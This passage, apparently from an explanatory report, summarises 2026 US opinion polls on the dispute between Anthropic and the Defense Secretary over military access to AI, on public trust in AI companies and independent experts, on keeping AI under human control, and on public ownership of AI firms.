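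Party loyalty probably explains much of that result. Only 14 percent of Republicans sided with Anthropic when Change Research's question named Hegseth, while 43 percent had supported company limits in Morning Consult's more general question. In late February, 56 percent of adults also told Morning Consult they had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

The advocacy group Demand Progress (2026) polled 1,251 likely voters in early March and found that 53 percent thought the government should not be able to compel unrestricted access to AI for military operations. Opposition was higher, at 66 percent, when the purpose was analyzing citizens' personal data.

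People can support limits set by companies without trusting the companies. In September, 74 percent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some people may simply want somebody to restrain the military, even a company they distrust.

When pollsters offer independent experts as an option, more people choose them than any other body. Morning Consult found that 22 percent of respondents trusted an independent scientific or ethics board most with decisions about AI, while 14 percent each chose the military and AI companies and 25 percent were unsure. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents could choose up to three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts got 48 percent, a new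 federal agency 33 percent, and AI companies and an international organization 21 percent each. Neither result settles who should appoint the experts or enforce their decisions, and elected officials would probably have to do both.

About eight in ten adults said in an AP-NORC poll that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The question did not specify which people should have that control. In the same poll, 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

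People can distrust the government and still support public ownership. In a survey reported in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026), 69 percent of respondents, apparently all employees, supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund. Views of government control also seem to depend on who is in power. Democrats used to be less skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI but are now more skeptical, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).
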